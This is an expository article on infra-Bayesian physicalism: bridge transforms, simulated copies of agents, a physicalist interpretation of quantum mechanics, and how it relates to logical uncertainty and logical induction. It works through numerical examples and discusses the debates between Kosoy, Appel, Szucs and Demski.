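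The original transform also allows versions of the world that run G on additional histories. These can't raise the loss either, because extra runs can only improve the outcome for the best-off copy and make the agent responsible for more of its actions. Kosoy proves the equality only for the original transform, but it should therefore also hold for the conservative bridge transform, which discards only these versions and keeps the ones that determine the worst case.

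The corollary is weaker evidence for the fair counterfactual than it may seem, because the naive counterfactual also gives a loss of W(π)(L), since it leaves only the universe in which G follows π everywhere. The two counterfactuals differ in how they treat false memories, which cannot arise under a causal law.

### Adding a computer

So far, every program in R has been the agent itself. If the agent also has a computer, Γ becomes Γ₁ × A^H, where Γ₁ covers the programs that don't involve the agent and A^H is the set of policies. One could instead ignore the other programs or count their outputs as physical facts. Kosoy proves in Proposition 2.16 that the agent's belief about where the world runs G can narrow but not widen when one goes from ignoring these programs to counting their outputs as physical facts, and from that to treating them as computations.

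A *Turing law* gives, for each policy, a joint belief about the destiny and the outputs of these other programs. In the simplest kind, a Turing environment, the agent's policy can affect the destiny but not the probabilities of the outputs. Suppose the agent thinks that 47 × 83 is 3,901 with probability 0.7 and 3,911 with probability 0.3. Under Kosoy and Appel's definition, the highest probabilities that any policy gives each answer must add up to no more than 1. Here the sum is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. If another policy changed the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, the sum would be 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, and the definition would exclude the case.

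Proposition 4.2 shows that any such belief splits into two parts, a distribution over Γ₁ and an ordinary environment for each member of Γ₁. The physicalist hypothesis places complete uncertainty about the policy between these two parts. Kosoy and Appel call this an assumption of no entanglement. The agent's policy may be correlated with the product, but every policy has to be possible whatever the product is. A program that simulates the agent violates this assumption, because its output can't vary independently of G's.

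The transform is harder to calculate here, and Proposition 4.4 only places it between two extremes, one where the world runs all the other programs and one where it need not run any of them. But α contains the same policies at both extremes, so the agent has the same experiences, and a selfish loss depends only on those experiences. The physicalist and Cartesian losses are therefore equal again (Corollary 4.5), provided that the computer's reports are accurate and the Cartesian loss depends only on the destiny.

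### Simulations of the agent

The agreement ends when something simulates the agent in a situation that never happens. If the agent uses its computer to simulate itself, Kosoy and Appel think the agent should expect to experience the simulation, which the Cartesian model does not allow for. A predictor that simulates the agent also ends the agreement. Problems with such predictors often have *pseudocausal* laws, under which the agent's choice in one situation can affect what happens in another. Roughly, the predictor may respond to what the agent would do in a situation, but only if the agent has some chance of reaching that situation and proving the prediction wrong.

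*Counterfactual mugging* is a standard example. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for money. On heads, it simulates asking the agent and rewards the real agent if the simulated one pays. The following losses are only illustrative.

| Policy when asked | Loss on tails | Loss of real agent on heads | Loss of simulated agent on heads | Cartesian loss | Physicalist loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
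| pay | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| refuse | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The Cartesian agent averages the first two losses and pays. On heads, the selfish physicalist agent uses the loss of whichever copy is better off. If it refuses to pay, that copy is the simulated one, with a loss of 0.3. The physicalist loss from refusing is therefore ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.3, and the agent refuses.

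Kosoy and Appel call this disagreement an artifact and suggest two ways to avoid it. The first is to assume that the predictor stops each simulation as soon as it has its answer, while the real agent lives on. Definition 3.1 then gives the simulated copy the loss of its worst possible ending. If that loss is 1, the real agent is the better-off copy, and refusing has a loss of 0.55 again. The second is to use an unselfish loss function that counts only copies in "baseline reality", which would require some way to identify them.

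The first solution relies on the rule that the best-off copy determines the loss, which the 2025 revision makes optional. It is also unclear why the result is an artifact. If an agent should expect to experience the simulations on its own computer, the same reasoning seems to apply to a predictor's simulations, and the Cartesian model may leave something out.

### Whether Solomonoff's prior already contains this agent

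The translation also works in the other direction, at least for selfish agents. A physicalist hypothesis constrains which histories the world runs G on, so we can redescribe a selfish physicalist agent as a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior. Solomonoff's prior is *universal*, meaning that for any computable prior there is a constant c such that Solomonoff's prior gives every string of data at least 2^(−c) times the probability that the computable prior gives it. A defender of AIXI might therefore argue that it already does everything a selfish physicalist agent can do, apart from a fixed delay.

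Kosoy and Appel answer that the constant is too large. The peculiar prior has to refer to the agent's source code, and also to its loss function if some hypotheses predict several copies. AIXI has no source code, and an intelligent agent that has source code needs a lot of it. Suppose we score an agent by the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a random policy does at least as well, as in the definition of physicalist intelligence, and draw the random policies from a simplicity prior. If the shortest program for the agent's policy has k bits, the prior draws that same policy with a probability of about 2^(−k), so the score can't be much more than k bits. An agent that scores 10,000 bits therefore needs a program at least about that long, and gives physicalism a prior weight of roughly 2^(−10,000) or less.

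The earlier bound on wrong predictions implies that an extra 10,000 bits allow at most 10,000 extra mistakes. The argument therefore doesn't rule out physicalism for an agent with a finite program. As with bridge rules, the argument matters mainly if some of those mistakes are irreversible.

A physicalist agent has the corresponding problem with a Cartesian world. Θ_W describes an environment that responds to the outputs of G, so writing it down requires G's code. If the code takes 10,000 bits and the environment takes 50, the hypothesis starts with a weight of about 2^(−10,050). By Corollary 4.3, the two theories evaluate policies the same way once they share a hypothesis, but they may need very different amounts of data to reach it, and a physicalist agent could be slow to discover a real boundary between itself and its environment.

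A prior that measures description length relative to the agent's own code would remove both penalties and might let existing Cartesian algorithms behave like physicalist ones. The prior's definition is circular because the agent's code includes the prior, but Kosoy and Appel think quining can probably resolve this.

These estimates also assume unlimited computation. With limited resources, a short program can be highly intelligent, so describing its code need not add a large penalty. Kosoy and Appel suggest that a similar penalty might come instead from the number of environment states that a Cartesian agent would need to represent a physicalist hypothesis. They have not worked this out, and doing so might require knowing how hard the bridge transform is to compute.

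### An AI that treats its user as the privileged observer

Kosoy's transcartesian agents combine the physicalist and Cartesian views. The AI finds itself in the world by searching for its own code, as a physicalist does, but it gives its user the privileged position that a Cartesian agent gives itself. Kosoy doubts that people are physicalists, partly because they are still confused about free will and about what they should expect to experience if there are copies of them.

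Let τ map each physical state to the user's history. If the user's code is G₀, then Θ may put mass on a pair (y, x) only if every action in τ(x) matches the output that y gives for G₀ at that point. The translation of a causal law is a special case in which the user is the agent, the physical state is a destiny, and τ is the identity.

Suppose the world runs Alice's code in a red room, with a loss of 0.2, and in a green room, with a loss of 0.9. The best-off-copy rule gives a loss of 0.2. A transcartesian hypothesis also specifies which history is Alice's, so the loss is 0.2 under one choice of τ and 0.9 under the other, even though the two hypotheses agree about all the physics and about which programs run. Kosoy also allows mixed loss functions, which depend on both the user's history and the pair (y, α). These have to obey the monotonicity principle only in their dependence on α.

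Because the map is a bridge rule, its length counts against the hypothesis. The AI needs such a map only for Alice's place in the world, not for its own. But the condition on Θ assumes that Alice's code G₀ is known. Nobody has a person's source code, so the AI would have to infer G₀ or be uncertain about it.

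## Quantum mechanics as a test case

An ordinary environment gives every policy a probability distribution over destinies, so one can translate it directly into a physicalist hypothesis. Quantum mechanics provides no such distribution over the histories of the physical world. It gives probabilities for the results of each possible measurement, but no joint probabilities for measurements that cannot be made together. Kosoy and Appel's 2021 paper left open what Φ and Θ should be for such a theory. Gergely Szucs proposed an answer in 2024, in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, starting from a question of Kosoy's and using several ideas Kosoy contributed. Kosoy had been unsure that the approach would work, and later regarded the result as a milestone.

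### States and measurements

The state of a quantum system is a vector of length 1 in a *Hilbert space*, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have many more dimensions. The smallest interesting system, a *qubit*, has a two-dimensional Hilbert space. It can be in the state |0⟩, the perpendicular state |1⟩, or a *superposition* of them, such as (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2.

An *observable* is a measurable quantity. It divides the space into perpendicular parts, one for each possible result. The probability of a result is the squared length of the state's component in the corresponding part, which is called the *Born rule*. Measuring whether the qubit above is 0 or 1 therefore gives each result with probability (1/√2)² = ½. Measuring whether its state lies along (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 or perpendicular to it would instead give the first result with certainty.

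Between measurements, the state changes by a *unitary* transformation, which preserves lengths and angles. Interpretations of quantum mechanics differ about what happens during a measurement. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the state *collapses* to the component that matches the result. In the many-worlds interpretation, the state never collapses, so the observer ends up in a superposition of having seen 0 and having seen 1. In this view, each component is a branch of reality. The de Broglie–Bohm interpretation adds particles with definite positions, and the quantum state guides their motion.

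### The construction

Szucs models an agent as a policy with a memory tape. At each step, the tape records a measurement of the environment and then the agent's response, which applies a unitary transformation to the environment. The quantum state never collapses, so each policy determines the joint state of the agent and environment at every time.

The physicalist hypothesis has these parts:

- Γ is the set of policies;
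- a physical state x lists one result for every observable of the whole system at every time;
- for each policy, the Born rule fixes the probabilities of each observable's results;
- the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its policy and about how the results of different observables are correlated.

For example, if two observables each give 0 or 1 with probability ½, their results may always match, always differ, or be independent. Kosoy considers this a natural choice, because quantum mechanics does not specify a joint distribution for observables that cannot be measured together. The construction is looser than necessary for compatible observables, because quantum mechanics does specify their joint probabilities. A joint measurement of two compatible observables counts as a third observable, and its results in x need not agree with those of the other two.

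A quantum system has infinitely many observables, but the bridge transform is defined only for a finite set Φ of physical states. Szucs applies the transform to every finite set of observables, drops the physical states, and keeps only the contributions that appear in every result. Adding an observable makes the physical description finer, so by Proposition 2.10 it can remove contributions but not add them.

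### One qubit and two responses

Szucs works through the smallest case in detail. The agent measures a qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 once and has two possible responses, here called left and right. This gives four policies, each named by its response to 0 and then its response to 1. LL always goes left, and RL goes right after 0 and left after 1.

Suppose the agent follows LL. On the Copenhagen interpretation, the probability that it does not see 0 is ½. The corresponding physicalist quantity is the highest probability that the agent's response to 0 is unrealized.

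Suppose first that the only observable is the content of the memory tape. Under LL, the tape reads "0, left" or "1, left", with probability ½ each. Under RL, it reads "0, right" or "1, left", again with probability ½ each. The two distributions overlap only on "1, left", which has probability ½ under both, so the response to 0 can be unrealized with probability ½, as on the Copenhagen interpretation.

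Other observables reveal more. Write |0L⟩, |0R⟩, |1L⟩ and |1R⟩ for the four possible records, with the qubit in the matching state. These vectors are perpendicular, and LL leads to the state (|0L⟩ + |1L⟩)/√2. Now measure whether the whole system, including the agent, lies along

v = (3|0L⟩ − |0R⟩ + |1L⟩ + |1R⟩)/√12.

This vector is perpendicular to the states that RL and RR produce, so a policy that goes right after 0 never gives this result. LL gives it with probability (4/√24)² = ⅔. The physical world therefore depends on the response to 0 with probability at least ⅔, so the response can be unrealized with probability at most ⅓.

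| Observables in the hypothesis | Highest probability that the response to 0 is unrealized |
|---|---|
| memory tape | 0.5 |
| memory tape and v | at most 0.333 |
| all | 0.134 |

The last figure is exactly 1 − √3/2. The states for LL and RL share one of their two components, which puts them at an angle of 60 degrees. The measurement that best distinguishes them gives one of its results with probability 0.933 under LL and 0.067 under RL, so the smallest possible overlap is 0.067 + 0.067 = 0.134. The state for RR is perpendicular to the state for LL, so a single measurement distinguishes them completely, and α can't contain both.

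The same calculation applies to the response to 1. The probability that one or both responses are unrealized is therefore at most 0.268, so the world runs the agent on both 0 and 1 with a probability of at least 0.73. Szucs makes the same point with a simpler measurement, which gives a minimum of ½.

The second copy of the agent appears only because Φ includes observables such as v, which measure the agent itself as a quantum object. Nobody could carry out such a measurement on a person. If Φ contained only the tape, a second copy would not be needed. The conclusion that there are many worlds therefore depends on what the hypothesis includes as physical.

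### How closely the probabilities agree

Szucs's Theorem 4.19 covers any number of steps and any environment of this kind, provided that the agent has at least two possible actions. Let E be a set of complete histories with Copenhagen probability p, and let u be the highest probability that the world runs the agent on none of them. Then

1 − √(1 − (1 − p)²) ≤ u ≤ 1 − p.

Reading the tape gives the upper limit, and comparing two policies that differ only within E gives the lower limit. The inner product of the policies' states is 1 − p, which limits how well any measurement can distinguish them. The qubit example, with p = ½, reaches the lower limit.

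If p is 0.01, u is between 0.859 and 0.99. If p is 0.99, u is at most 0.01. Unlikely experiences can therefore be absent with high probability, while very likely ones are almost certainly realized. If the agent measures 1,000 such qubits, the Born probability that fewer than 40% or more than 60% of the results are 0 is below one in 100 million, so u for that outcome is at least 0.9998.

The theorem shows only that the hypothesis does not require the existence of a copy of the agent that sees such a strange record. It does not show that no such copy exists, because the original transform never rules out that a program is running.

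It is also unclear how much of the many-worlds picture holds for agents with many possible actions. Szucs remarks that the two interpretations seem to agree exactly on u in the limit of infinitely many actions, and that the agent might then have only one copy, but leaves this limit for further study. A calculation with the counterpart of v also suggests this. For that measurement, with n actions, the probability that the response to 0 is unrealized is at most (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is ⅓ for two actions but 0.497 for a hundred. The bound rises with n because each alternative action allows its own set α, and the mass on these sets can add up.

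The Copenhagen interpretation and Szucs's model also treat incomplete histories differently. Under Copenhagen, an agent that reaches the middle of an experiment is certain to reach some end of it. In Szucs's model, the highest probability that none of a partial history's completions is realized can exceed the highest probability that the partial history itself is unrealized. Szucs loosely compares this to branches disappearing.

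### Agreement about decisions

Suppose a selfish agent loses nothing if it sees 0 and loses 1 if it sees 1. The Copenhagen loss is 0.5. The physicalist loss is 0.134, because the 2021 loss function uses the loss of the best-off copy, and the copy that sees 0 is absent with probability at most 0.134. For every policy, the physicalist loss is at most the Copenhagen loss.

This difference can persist indefinitely. If the agent's actions leave the qubit unchanged, every later measurement repeats the first result, and the average loss per step does not approach the Copenhagen value.

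Theorem 4.26 excludes such cases with two assumptions. Each measurement result must identify a single state of the environment, and from any such state the agent must have some policy that reaches any other with nonzero probability. Most choices of unitary transformation meet this second assumption. Under both assumptions, the difference between the lowest achievable losses in the two interpretations grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the difference per step approaches zero. Szucs also proves that an optimal policy for the physicalist agent is close to optimal by the Copenhagen standard over a long enough period.

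### Comparison with other interpretations

Szucs describes the model as a form of the many-worlds interpretation, since there is no collapse and several copies of the agent can have different experiences. Unlike the usual version, it gives a definite way to assign probabilities to sets of branches. But the model assumes the Born rule, so Szucs shows what the rule implies about running programs without explaining why it holds. Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, also started from the idea that observers are computations, and considered deriving the Born rule the central problem for most realist interpretations.

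In a later review of Szucs's work, Kosoy concluded that some branches are realized and others are not, according to a well-defined probability distribution. This conclusion goes beyond the theorems, because the transform Szucs used allows every branch to be realized.

Kosoy objects that the Copenhagen interpretation gives probabilities only for observations, so an agent that cares about anything else can't calculate its expected loss. The interpretation can also lead two observers to different expectations, as in the *Wigner's friend* thought experiment. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including the friend.

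Suppose the friend sees "up" or "down" with equal probability and then chooses action 0 or 1. If the friend always chooses 0, the laboratory ends up in the superposition (|up, 0⟩ + |down, 0⟩)/√2. Wigner can choose a measurement of the laboratory that always gives "plus" for this state. But a friend who sees "up" and thinks this collapsed the state expects "plus" or "minus" with probability ½ each.

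The disagreement can affect what the friend does. Suppose, for illustration, that "plus" has a loss of 0 and "minus" a loss of 1. If the friend always chooses 1, Wigner gets some other result, to which we assign a loss of 0.3.

| Friend's policy | Expected loss with collapse | Expected loss without collapse |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| always 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A friend chooses 1 if they believe in collapse and 0 otherwise. Szucs finds that, in a decision of this kind, a physicalist friend makes the choice that is best if there is no collapse. Kosoy thinks physicalist observers will always have consistent expectations, but has not fully formalized the claim.

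A reader of Szucs's work replied that Wigner and the friend disagree only about when the collapse happened, not about anything they measure, so the Copenhagen interpretation remains consistent as a tool for prediction. This seems right if one does not treat collapse as a real event. But the reply doesn't help an agent that must choose an action before Wigner's measurement, or one whose goals concern things it never observes.

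The de Broglie–Bohm interpretation provides a real history with definite probabilities. Kosoy objects that it makes observations depend only on positions, and that it requires a preferred frame of reference, contrary to relativity. Szucs's construction treats all observables alike, and he expects it to extend to relativistic theories, though the model itself is not relativistic. A reader asked whether the construction represents quantum states as probability distributions, and how these could capture effects such as interference. Kosoy replied that no theorem forbids such a representation in general, and that the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation already uses one. Bell's theorem rules out only local hidden variables, whose influences never travel faster than light. Kosoy added that the theorem does not cover sets of distributions or several coexisting worlds. It is not known whether Szucs's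 interpretation is local.

### Choosing a set of histories

Another reader asked whether infra-Bayesian decision theory could be combined with any mathematically precise interpretation. The reader's examples were a Bohmian universe with a definite starting state and the physicist James Hartle's version of *consistent histories*, which describes reality using a chosen set of coarse histories that do not interfere.

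Szucs, who posts as Yegreg, considered two ways to do this. The first is to minimize the loss in the worst of a set M of possible worlds, which ignores how much weight quantum mechanics gives each world. The second, more usual way is to give each world m a probability pₘ, equal to the squared length of its component of the quantum state, and minimize the expected loss ΣpₘL(m). This can cover both of the reader's examples.

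Szucs objects that the expected loss depends on the choice of physical states Φ and set of worlds M, both of which an agent inside the universe has to construct. In the qubit example, dividing the final state according to the tape gives two histories with probability ½ each. Dividing it into the state that LL produces and everything perpendicular to that state gives one history with probability 1. A loss function for the first set of histories has no obvious meaning for the second. A physicalist loss function avoids this problem because it does not refer to physical states.

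This solves the problem of defining the loss, but the expected loss still depends on Φ. In the qubit example, an agent calculates a loss of 0.5 if its hypothesis includes only the tape, and 0.134 if it includes every observable. Szucs's construction avoids an arbitrary choice by including all observables, but someone who accepts the Bohmian account would have reason to include only positions.

The model also assumes much of what a physicalist agent is supposed to discover. It separates the agent from the environment in advance, and the laws of motion refer directly to the agent's policy. Szucs would prefer to start from an impartial description of the universe and use a "theory of origin" to explain how the agent arises in it, but nobody has formalized such a theory.

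### What the conservative transform changes

Several of Szucs's proofs use the monotonicity principle, so Kosoy cautions that the results need rechecking for the conservative bridge transform. As of June 2026, Yegreg's posts did not include such a check.

Part of the check seems straightforward. A program that is unrealized for some α is also unrealized for any larger α. The conservative transform keeps the contributions with the largest sets α, so for any finite set of observables it doesn't change the highest probability that a program is unrealized. The limits in Theorem 4.19 should therefore carry over, as should the losses based on the best-off copy.

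Combining infinitely many observables is harder, because Szucs's method relies on each new observable narrowing the answer, and the conservative transform does not guarantee this. Loss functions that violate the monotonicity principle, such as an average over all copies of the agent, would also need new theorems. The conservative transform might show that some branches are not realized, as Kosoy's summary requires, but nobody has calculated which ones.

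## Uncertainty about mathematics

The agent in the quantum model knows its own source code but is uncertain what that code will output. This is *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about something that follows from what one already knows. For example, someone who knows how to multiply may be uncertain what 47 × 83 is until they work it out.

Real agents have to act before they finish their calculations, but ordinary probability theory does not allow them to be uncertain about the results. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The rules of arithmetic imply that 47 × 83 is 3,901, so a Bayesian who is certain of the rules must already be certain of the product. Similarly, a Bayesian who is certain of a program's code must be certain of its output, even if the program would take a century to run.

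### Impossible assignments

The set Γ avoids this problem because it includes computational universes in which some arithmetic programs have incorrect outputs. Its only logical constraint is that every program has exactly one output.

This also lets the agent suppose, in a limited sense, that a mathematical truth is false. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism already provides such suppositions, since the agent can keep only the contributions that agree with a given answer. But this works only while the agent's hypothesis leaves the answer open. Once the hypothesis excludes 3,911, supposing that the product is 3,911 leaves no mass, and every loss has an expected value of 0. The method is therefore not useful in the case Filan had asked about, where one supposes that a statement one has already proved is false.

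Some mathematical statements are not about the output of any one program. Filan's example in the 2022 interview was the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. Under this conjecture, the infinitely many nontrivial zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. Kosoy pointed out that a program can check this only for a finite part of the line. R can contain many such checks, and a hypothesis can require all of them to succeed, but Γ does not represent the general statement separately.

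R also contains programs that never halt. The agent can't remove them all, because no program can determine for every program whether it halts. Γ gives them outputs anyway, so strictly speaking no computational universe is the true one. These fictitious outputs are harmless in themselves, but a hypothesis can still imply something false about such a program. For example, if it implies that the program's output will be on a screen by noon, a blank screen at noon refutes it.

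### An agent with a computer

In 2019 Kosoy proposed *Turing reinforcement learning*, in which a learning agent is connected to a computer and can use it to run any program for a limited time. The agent's prior assumes that the computer's outputs are consistent. Its hypotheses can describe part of the world as behaving like a certain program, and the agent decides which programs are worth running.

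Kosoy's main argument for this design is that an agent can learn a hypothesis that is simple but slow to use, then use computation to find a faster substitute. As an invented example, suppose an agent plays chess endgames against an opponent who follows a short program that searches every possible continuation. The agent can learn this from a few games, because the program takes few bits to describe, but running it takes an hour per move. A huge table could give the same moves immediately. Learning from games alone that the table matches the opponent's moves would take far too long, because the table takes millions of bits to describe. But the agent can use its computer between games to test whether the table agrees with the search and, if it does, play from the table.

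Kosoy hoped to prove that the number of observations an agent needs depends only on the complexity of its physical hypothesis, and that the complexity of its mathematical hypothesis affects only how much the agent must calculate. At the time, Kosoy called the idea half-baked and had not worked out the details.

Physicalism starts from an agent of this kind. Kosoy and Appel write dCy if the destiny d is consistent with the computational universe y. For example, suppose the action a is to run program r on a computer, and the observation o is that the output is i. If o follows a in d, then dCy holds only if y(r) = i. They leave the rest of the relation open so that it can describe any kind of computer.

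Because of this relation's role in the fair counterfactual, an agent whose computer reports 3,911 for 47 × 83 chooses its action as if the report had to be true. If the computer reports 3,901 in the morning and 3,911 in the afternoon, no universe is consistent with both reports. The agent's policy after that history has no effect on its policy loss, so the theory does not determine what the agent should do. The theory assumes that the agent trusts its computer, and the agent cannot plan for the computer's mistakes.

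Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism deals with logical uncertainty to some extent, and that adding a computer improves the account. Physicalism uses this account, without adding to it, to answer the separate question of whether the world runs the programs the agent is uncertain about.

### Learning a mathematical fact

Suppose programs P and Q each output 0 or 1, and a lamp lights if their outputs are equal. The agent knows how the lamp works but nothing about the outputs. Let 01 be the universe in which P outputs 0 and Q outputs 1, and define 00, 10 and 11 similarly. When the lamp is lit, α can be {00, 11}, so neither program has to be realized.

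The agent now learns that P outputs 0, which leaves the universes in F = {00, 01}. It can take this into account in two ways:

- It can restrict its hypothesis to F and then apply the bridge transform. A lit lamp now occurs only with 00, so α is {00}.
- It can apply the transform first, keep only the contributions whose true universe is in F, and then remove from α every universe outside F. This trims {00, 11} to {00}.

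By Proposition 2.14, the two methods always agree:

Br(Θ ∩ ⊤_{F×Φ}) = (id_Γ × ∩F × id_Φ)_*(Br(Θ) ∩ ⊤_{F×2^Γ×Φ}),

where ∩F is the function that trims α to α ∩ F. The second half of the proposition says that the agent can also delete the excluded universes from Γ itself without changing the result.

Both programs are now realized. Anyone who knows P's output can infer Q's from the lamp, and P counts as realized because the transform treats every fact that is certain under a hypothesis as manifest. Without the trimming, α would still contain 11, which the agent has ruled out.

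Trimming also weakens one objection to the conservative bridge transform. In the earlier counterexample, α changed from {1, 2} to {1} when the agent became certain of the output. Trimming {1, 2} to the universes that the agent still allows also gives {1}. At least in this case, then, the reversal is what one would expect from learning a mathematical fact.

Adding a third program that outputs 1 if P and Q have equal outputs and 0 otherwise gives Γ eight universes. In four of them, the third program's output is incorrect for the outputs of P and Q. If the hypothesis already excludes those four, then by Proposition 2.15 the agent can leave the third program out, apply the transform, and fill in the missing output afterwards. When the lamp is lit, {00, 11} becomes {001, 111}. The third program outputs 1 in both universes, so it is realized even though P and Q need not be.

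Dropping the program reduces the number of substitutions to check from nearly 17 million to 4^4 = 256. But the agent can drop it only if it is certain of the dependence. An agent that has not yet noticed that 47 × 83 equals 83 × 47 must keep both programs.

### Treating mathematics as physics

An agent that only wants to know whether the world runs P can ignore Q, treat Q's output as part of the physical state, or treat that output as mathematics. By Proposition 2.16, each treatment gives an answer at least as narrow as the previous one does.

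In the lamp example, if we ignore Q, the lamp may be lit or dark whatever P outputs, so P may be unrealized. If the physical state includes Q's output, P must be realized, because the lamp and Q's output together determine P's output.

The difference between physics and mathematics appears when probabilities are involved. Suppose there is only one physical state, and the hypothesis leaves P's output completely open. Q outputs 0 with probability 0.7 if P outputs 0, and with probability 0.4 if P outputs 1. (When Q counts as mathematics, P is unrealized if its output varies among the members of α that have the true output for Q.)

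| Treatment of Q | Highest mass on "P is unrealized" |
|---|---|
| ignored | 1 |
| physics | 0.7 |
| mathematics | 0.4 |

The middle figure is the same as for the program with a faint physical trace. To get the last one, let m₀ be the mass on "P is unrealized" where Q outputs 0, and m₁ the mass where Q outputs 1. When Q counts as mathematics, a substitution can make P output 1 wherever Q outputs 0, and 0 wherever Q outputs 1. If a member of Θ gives weight w to the case where P outputs 0, then m₀ ≤ 0.4(1 − w) and m₁ ≤ 0.3w, so m₀ + m₁ ≤ 0.4.

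In this case, the world runs P under every contribution with a total mass of 1, and only contributions with less mass leave P unrealized.

The last answer is probably not the best one. With a single physical state, nothing physical can depend on P, and P counts as running under the transform only because the hypothesis gives exact probabilities for Q. The same thing happened earlier when an agent gave each output of a program a probability of ½. The answer is more informative only in the sense that it leaves fewer possibilities open.

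### Knowing about an output without running the program

One can know a lot about 47 × 83 without multiplying. The product ends in 1, because 7 × 3 is 21. It lies between 40 × 80 = 3,200 and 50 × 90 = 4,500. It leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 9, since 47 and 83 each leave a remainder of 2. Only 14 numbers meet all three conditions. If nothing else in the world depends on the product, α can contain universes with any of these 14 products, and the multiplication is only partially realized.

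This distinction matters to an agent that cares which programs the world runs, for example to avoid mindcrime. If the agent uses rules of thumb about a person, the world runs a program that answers a rough question about the person, but not the program that computes the person's experience in detail.

The distinction depends on the detailed program having many possible outputs. If the only question is yes-or-no, a guess that is right nine times out of ten, whatever the true answer, has the same effect as the calculator that errs one time in ten, so the world must run the yes-or-no program with a probability of at least 0.8. Reliably knowing an output is therefore hard to distinguish from running a program that produces it.

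A loss function that counts only fully realized programs also has a loophole, because an AI could narrow the possible experiences from 14 to 2 without penalty. Kosoy and Appel's definitions can represent partial realization, but they do not determine how bad it is to partially realize someone's suffering.

Under the 2025 revision, the agent can't be confident in an output that nothing computes, and it also can't assign probabilities to the outputs that remain.

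### A market for mathematical sentences

Mathematicians do make such estimates, and *logical induction* is a theory of how to make them well. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues set it out in 2016 in *Logical Induction*. A reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences such as "the 10^100th digit of π is 7" and revises them every day. Each probability is the price of a note that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A deductive process, such as a theorem prover, gradually adds proved facts, and traders buy and sell notes using any strategy a computer can carry out in polynomial time. The reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

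Suppose the market always charged $0.30 for a note that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is 7. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader who sold the notes would make an average of $0.20 on each. So the prices must approach $0.10 for digits the reasoner cannot yet calculate. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability, so a note on one sentence never costs more than a note on a sentence it implies. The reasoner learns many patterns in mathematics before the theorem prover can confirm them.

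These guarantees concern the long run, and the prices can contradict one another on any given day. The algorithm is far too slow to use. The theory does not specify how to act on the prices. It also has no counterpart to α, so the algorithm can assign a price to a sentence about a program's output but cannot determine whether the world runs the program.

A commenter on *Towards a Formal Scientific Epistemology* notes a useful feature that the two theories do share. Both allow a hypothesis to leave some questions open, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't determine the half-life of tritium. A trader can decline to bet on a sentence, and an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the sentence's truth value unspecified.

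Kosoy and Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, have debated which theory is the better starting point. Demski thinks a theory of rational agents should represent them as respecting logic, for example by being certain of every tautology with a short enough proof. Infra-Bayesianism does not require this. Demski thinks we therefore learn less about good reasoning from infra-Bayesianism, but does not claim that an infra-Bayesian agent would make worse decisions.

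Kosoy objects to logical induction because an agent has no reason to fear traders it will never meet. For Kosoy, beliefs matter because they help an agent achieve its goals, so requirements on beliefs should come from guarantees about loss. Demski accepts this as a weakness, but replies that arguments about exploitable bets have repeatedly led to principles that are attractive for other reasons.

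Demski and Kosoy also disagree about goals that no finite calculation can settle, such as wanting someone to press a button eventually, since the agent can never observe that nobody will ever press it. Demski thinks logical induction offers a way to reason about such goals and doesn't want to exclude them from human values. Kosoy doubts that they make sense, and would accept a theory that excluded them if it were otherwise right.

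### Whether rationality requires the update

Demski also argues that rationality may not require infra-Bayesian updates. Infra-Bayesian agents, like Bayesian ones, change their beliefs by a fixed rule when they learn that something is true. But people also change their minds by thinking. Someone may sleep on a decision and wake up with a firmer opinion, without being able to name anything they learned. *Radical probabilism* is the view that such a change can be rational. Logical induction permits many ways of revising beliefs, as long as no trader can exploit them.

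Kosoy replied that an agent with a computer already behaves this way if one looks only at its beliefs about the physical world. Suppose an agent thinks a certain program describes the tides in a harbour, and runs the program overnight. By morning it has new beliefs about the harbour without having observed it. Someone who didn't know about the calculation would see no cause for the change, but the agent has updated in the usual way on the program's output.

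This explains how thinking can change an agent's beliefs, but it requires the theorist to list the hidden evidence. Demski would rather have a general account of which changes are rational, whatever causes them. Kosoy thinks Turing reinforcement learning can represent any such reasoner, because the agent can treat the reasoner as a program and learn to trust its output. Both recognize that this could take much more computation than reasoning the same way directly, so the argument shows that the theory is general but not that it is practical.

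Demski suspected that a broader theory would contain both approaches, perhaps through a market with separate buying and selling prices. If the market sold notes on a sentence for $0.60 and bought them back for $0.30, the gap would resemble Knightian uncertainty between probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6.

### A market of infra-Bayesian hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, combined the two approaches differently. In their market, the bettors have infra-Bayesian models, but the price is a single probability distribution. An agent repeatedly chooses an action and observes an outcome. There is one bettor per model, and each model assigns every action a set of possible distributions over outcomes.

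Before each outcome, the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth will stay the same whatever happens. A bettor gains on average if its model is true and the odds lie outside the set that the model allows. It can never own more than all the wealth in the market, so the odds cannot stay far outside that set for long. Appel and Kosoy measure the distance with the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With |H| models, the expected distances add up to at most

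ln(2|H|/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 12, however many rounds there are.

Accuracy in this sense is not enough for good decisions. Suppose the true model guarantees only that an action gives an average reward of at least 0.7, and the real average is 0.8. Odds that predict 0.9 are consistent with the model but too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the odds predict more reward than the agent receives.

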